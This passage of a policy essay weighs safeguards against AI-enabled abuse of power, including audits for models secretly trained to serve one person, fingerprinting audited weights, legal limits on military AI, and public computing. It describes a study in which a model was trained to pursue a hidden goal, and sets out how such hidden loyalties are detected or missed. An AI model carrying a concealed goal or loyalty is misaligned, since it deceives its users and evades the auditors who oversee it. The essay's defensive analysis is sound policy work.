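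Auditing is also the main defense against a model secretly trained to serve one person. In 2025, Anthropic trained a model to pursue a hidden goal and asked four teams to identify it. The three teams that could study the model's weights and training data succeeded, while the fourth, which could only send the model requests, failed. The test was easier than a real audit because the teams knew something was wrong with the model. It still suggests that a rule against secret loyalties needs to give auditors the weights and data, though neither has to be public.

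A clean audit doesn't help if the company installs a different model afterwards. To guard against this, an auditor can compute a fingerprint of the audited model's file, a short code that changes if anyone alters a single weight. The army can then check that each robot runs the file with that fingerprint. This would work about equally well for open and closed models. Auditors would have to repeat the work for each new version, and someone other than the head of state would need the power to stop the purchase.

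### Courts, soldiers and suppliers who refuse

Laws can forbid particular uses of AI, whoever owns the model. The Posse Comitatus Act of 1878 limits the US Army's role in policing. In September 2025 a federal judge ruled that the government had broken that law by using troops for police work in Los Angeles, although an appeals court paused his order. Such rulings constrain a president only while officers obey the courts. If AI replaces the officers, legislators would need another check, such as requiring people from separate institutions to approve any use of armed AI systems inside the country.

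The company that hosts a military's AI could also refuse to help with something unlawful, as an officer might, but the government can punish it for refusing. The Stimson Center points out that Washington tightened its AI policy soon after a public clash over the military use of Claude, and worries that officials could use model reviews and export controls to discipline companies.

Open weights remove this check. A ministry that has downloaded a model can use it for anything without the developer's permission, and license terms didn't stop Chinese military researchers from using Meta's models. Supporters of open release who fear governments more than companies should worry about this, because publication gives a would-be dictator a model that no supplier can withdraw. In America or China he could probably build or seize one anyway, but in a smaller country he might not be able to.

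### Public computing power

If unequal access to chips keeps power concentrated, governments could buy chips for everyone to use. Since 2024, the United States has run a pilot National AI Research Resource, which gives researchers computing time, some of it donated by companies. Britain opened the Isambard-AI supercomputer in Bristol in 2025 with 5,448 Nvidia chips, and Kahn mentions a further £1.1 billion British plan for AI hardware.

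Isambard-AI would need about three and a half months, doing nothing else, to match the largest Chinese training run, by the same calculation used earlier for those runs. OpenAI has about 300 times as much computing power. Public machines of this size are enough for researchers to test other people's models and look for hidden behavior, but far too small to compete with the leaders. Countries could build something larger together, but everyone would then have to trust the governments in charge of it, and those governments would face the same question of whether to publish the weights of a frontier model.

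### What still works where attack is cheap

| | Company cuts off or exploits customers | Company hides a loyalty in its model | Government turns AI on its citizens |
|---|---|---|---|
| Guaranteed access | Prevents it, if courts are quick | No effect | No effect |
| Several developers | Makes it much harder | Rivals might expose it | Helps only if they are in different countries |
| Outside auditors | Little effect | Could find it, with the weights and data | Could expose it, unless the government dismisses them |
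| Legal limits on military use | No effect | Little effect | Prevent it while people enforce the rulings |
| Public computing power | Gives researchers an alternative | Lets more people test for it | No effect |
| Open weights, months behind | Makes it harder | Helps only with published models | Little effect |

None of the first five measures gives a dangerous model to a million strangers. In biology, where wide access mostly helps attackers, that is a decisive advantage over publishing the weights. Against a company that abuses its position, several of these measures together would probably work better than an old open model, because they apply to the unreleased systems that give the company its power.

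Nearly all of these checks depend on the same government, which weakens them. Suppose an abuse succeeds only if an auditor, a court and a military officer all fail to stop it, and each has a 10% chance of failing. If they fail independently, one attempt in a thousand succeeds. If one president can dismiss all three, and has a 10% chance of getting away with it, about one attempt in ten succeeds. Putting some of the checks abroad, or under officials whom the president can't dismiss, does more good than adding another check under the same authority.

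I would not expect any of these checks to restrain a government that already controls its courts and evaluators. A lagging open model wouldn't restrain it either if attack is cheaper than defense, and it would also arm extremists. These checks are better used while a government still needs the people who enforce them. The examples so far are a few voluntary programs, most of them less than a year old, and nobody has yet seen an evaluator stop a company from doing something it badly wanted to do.
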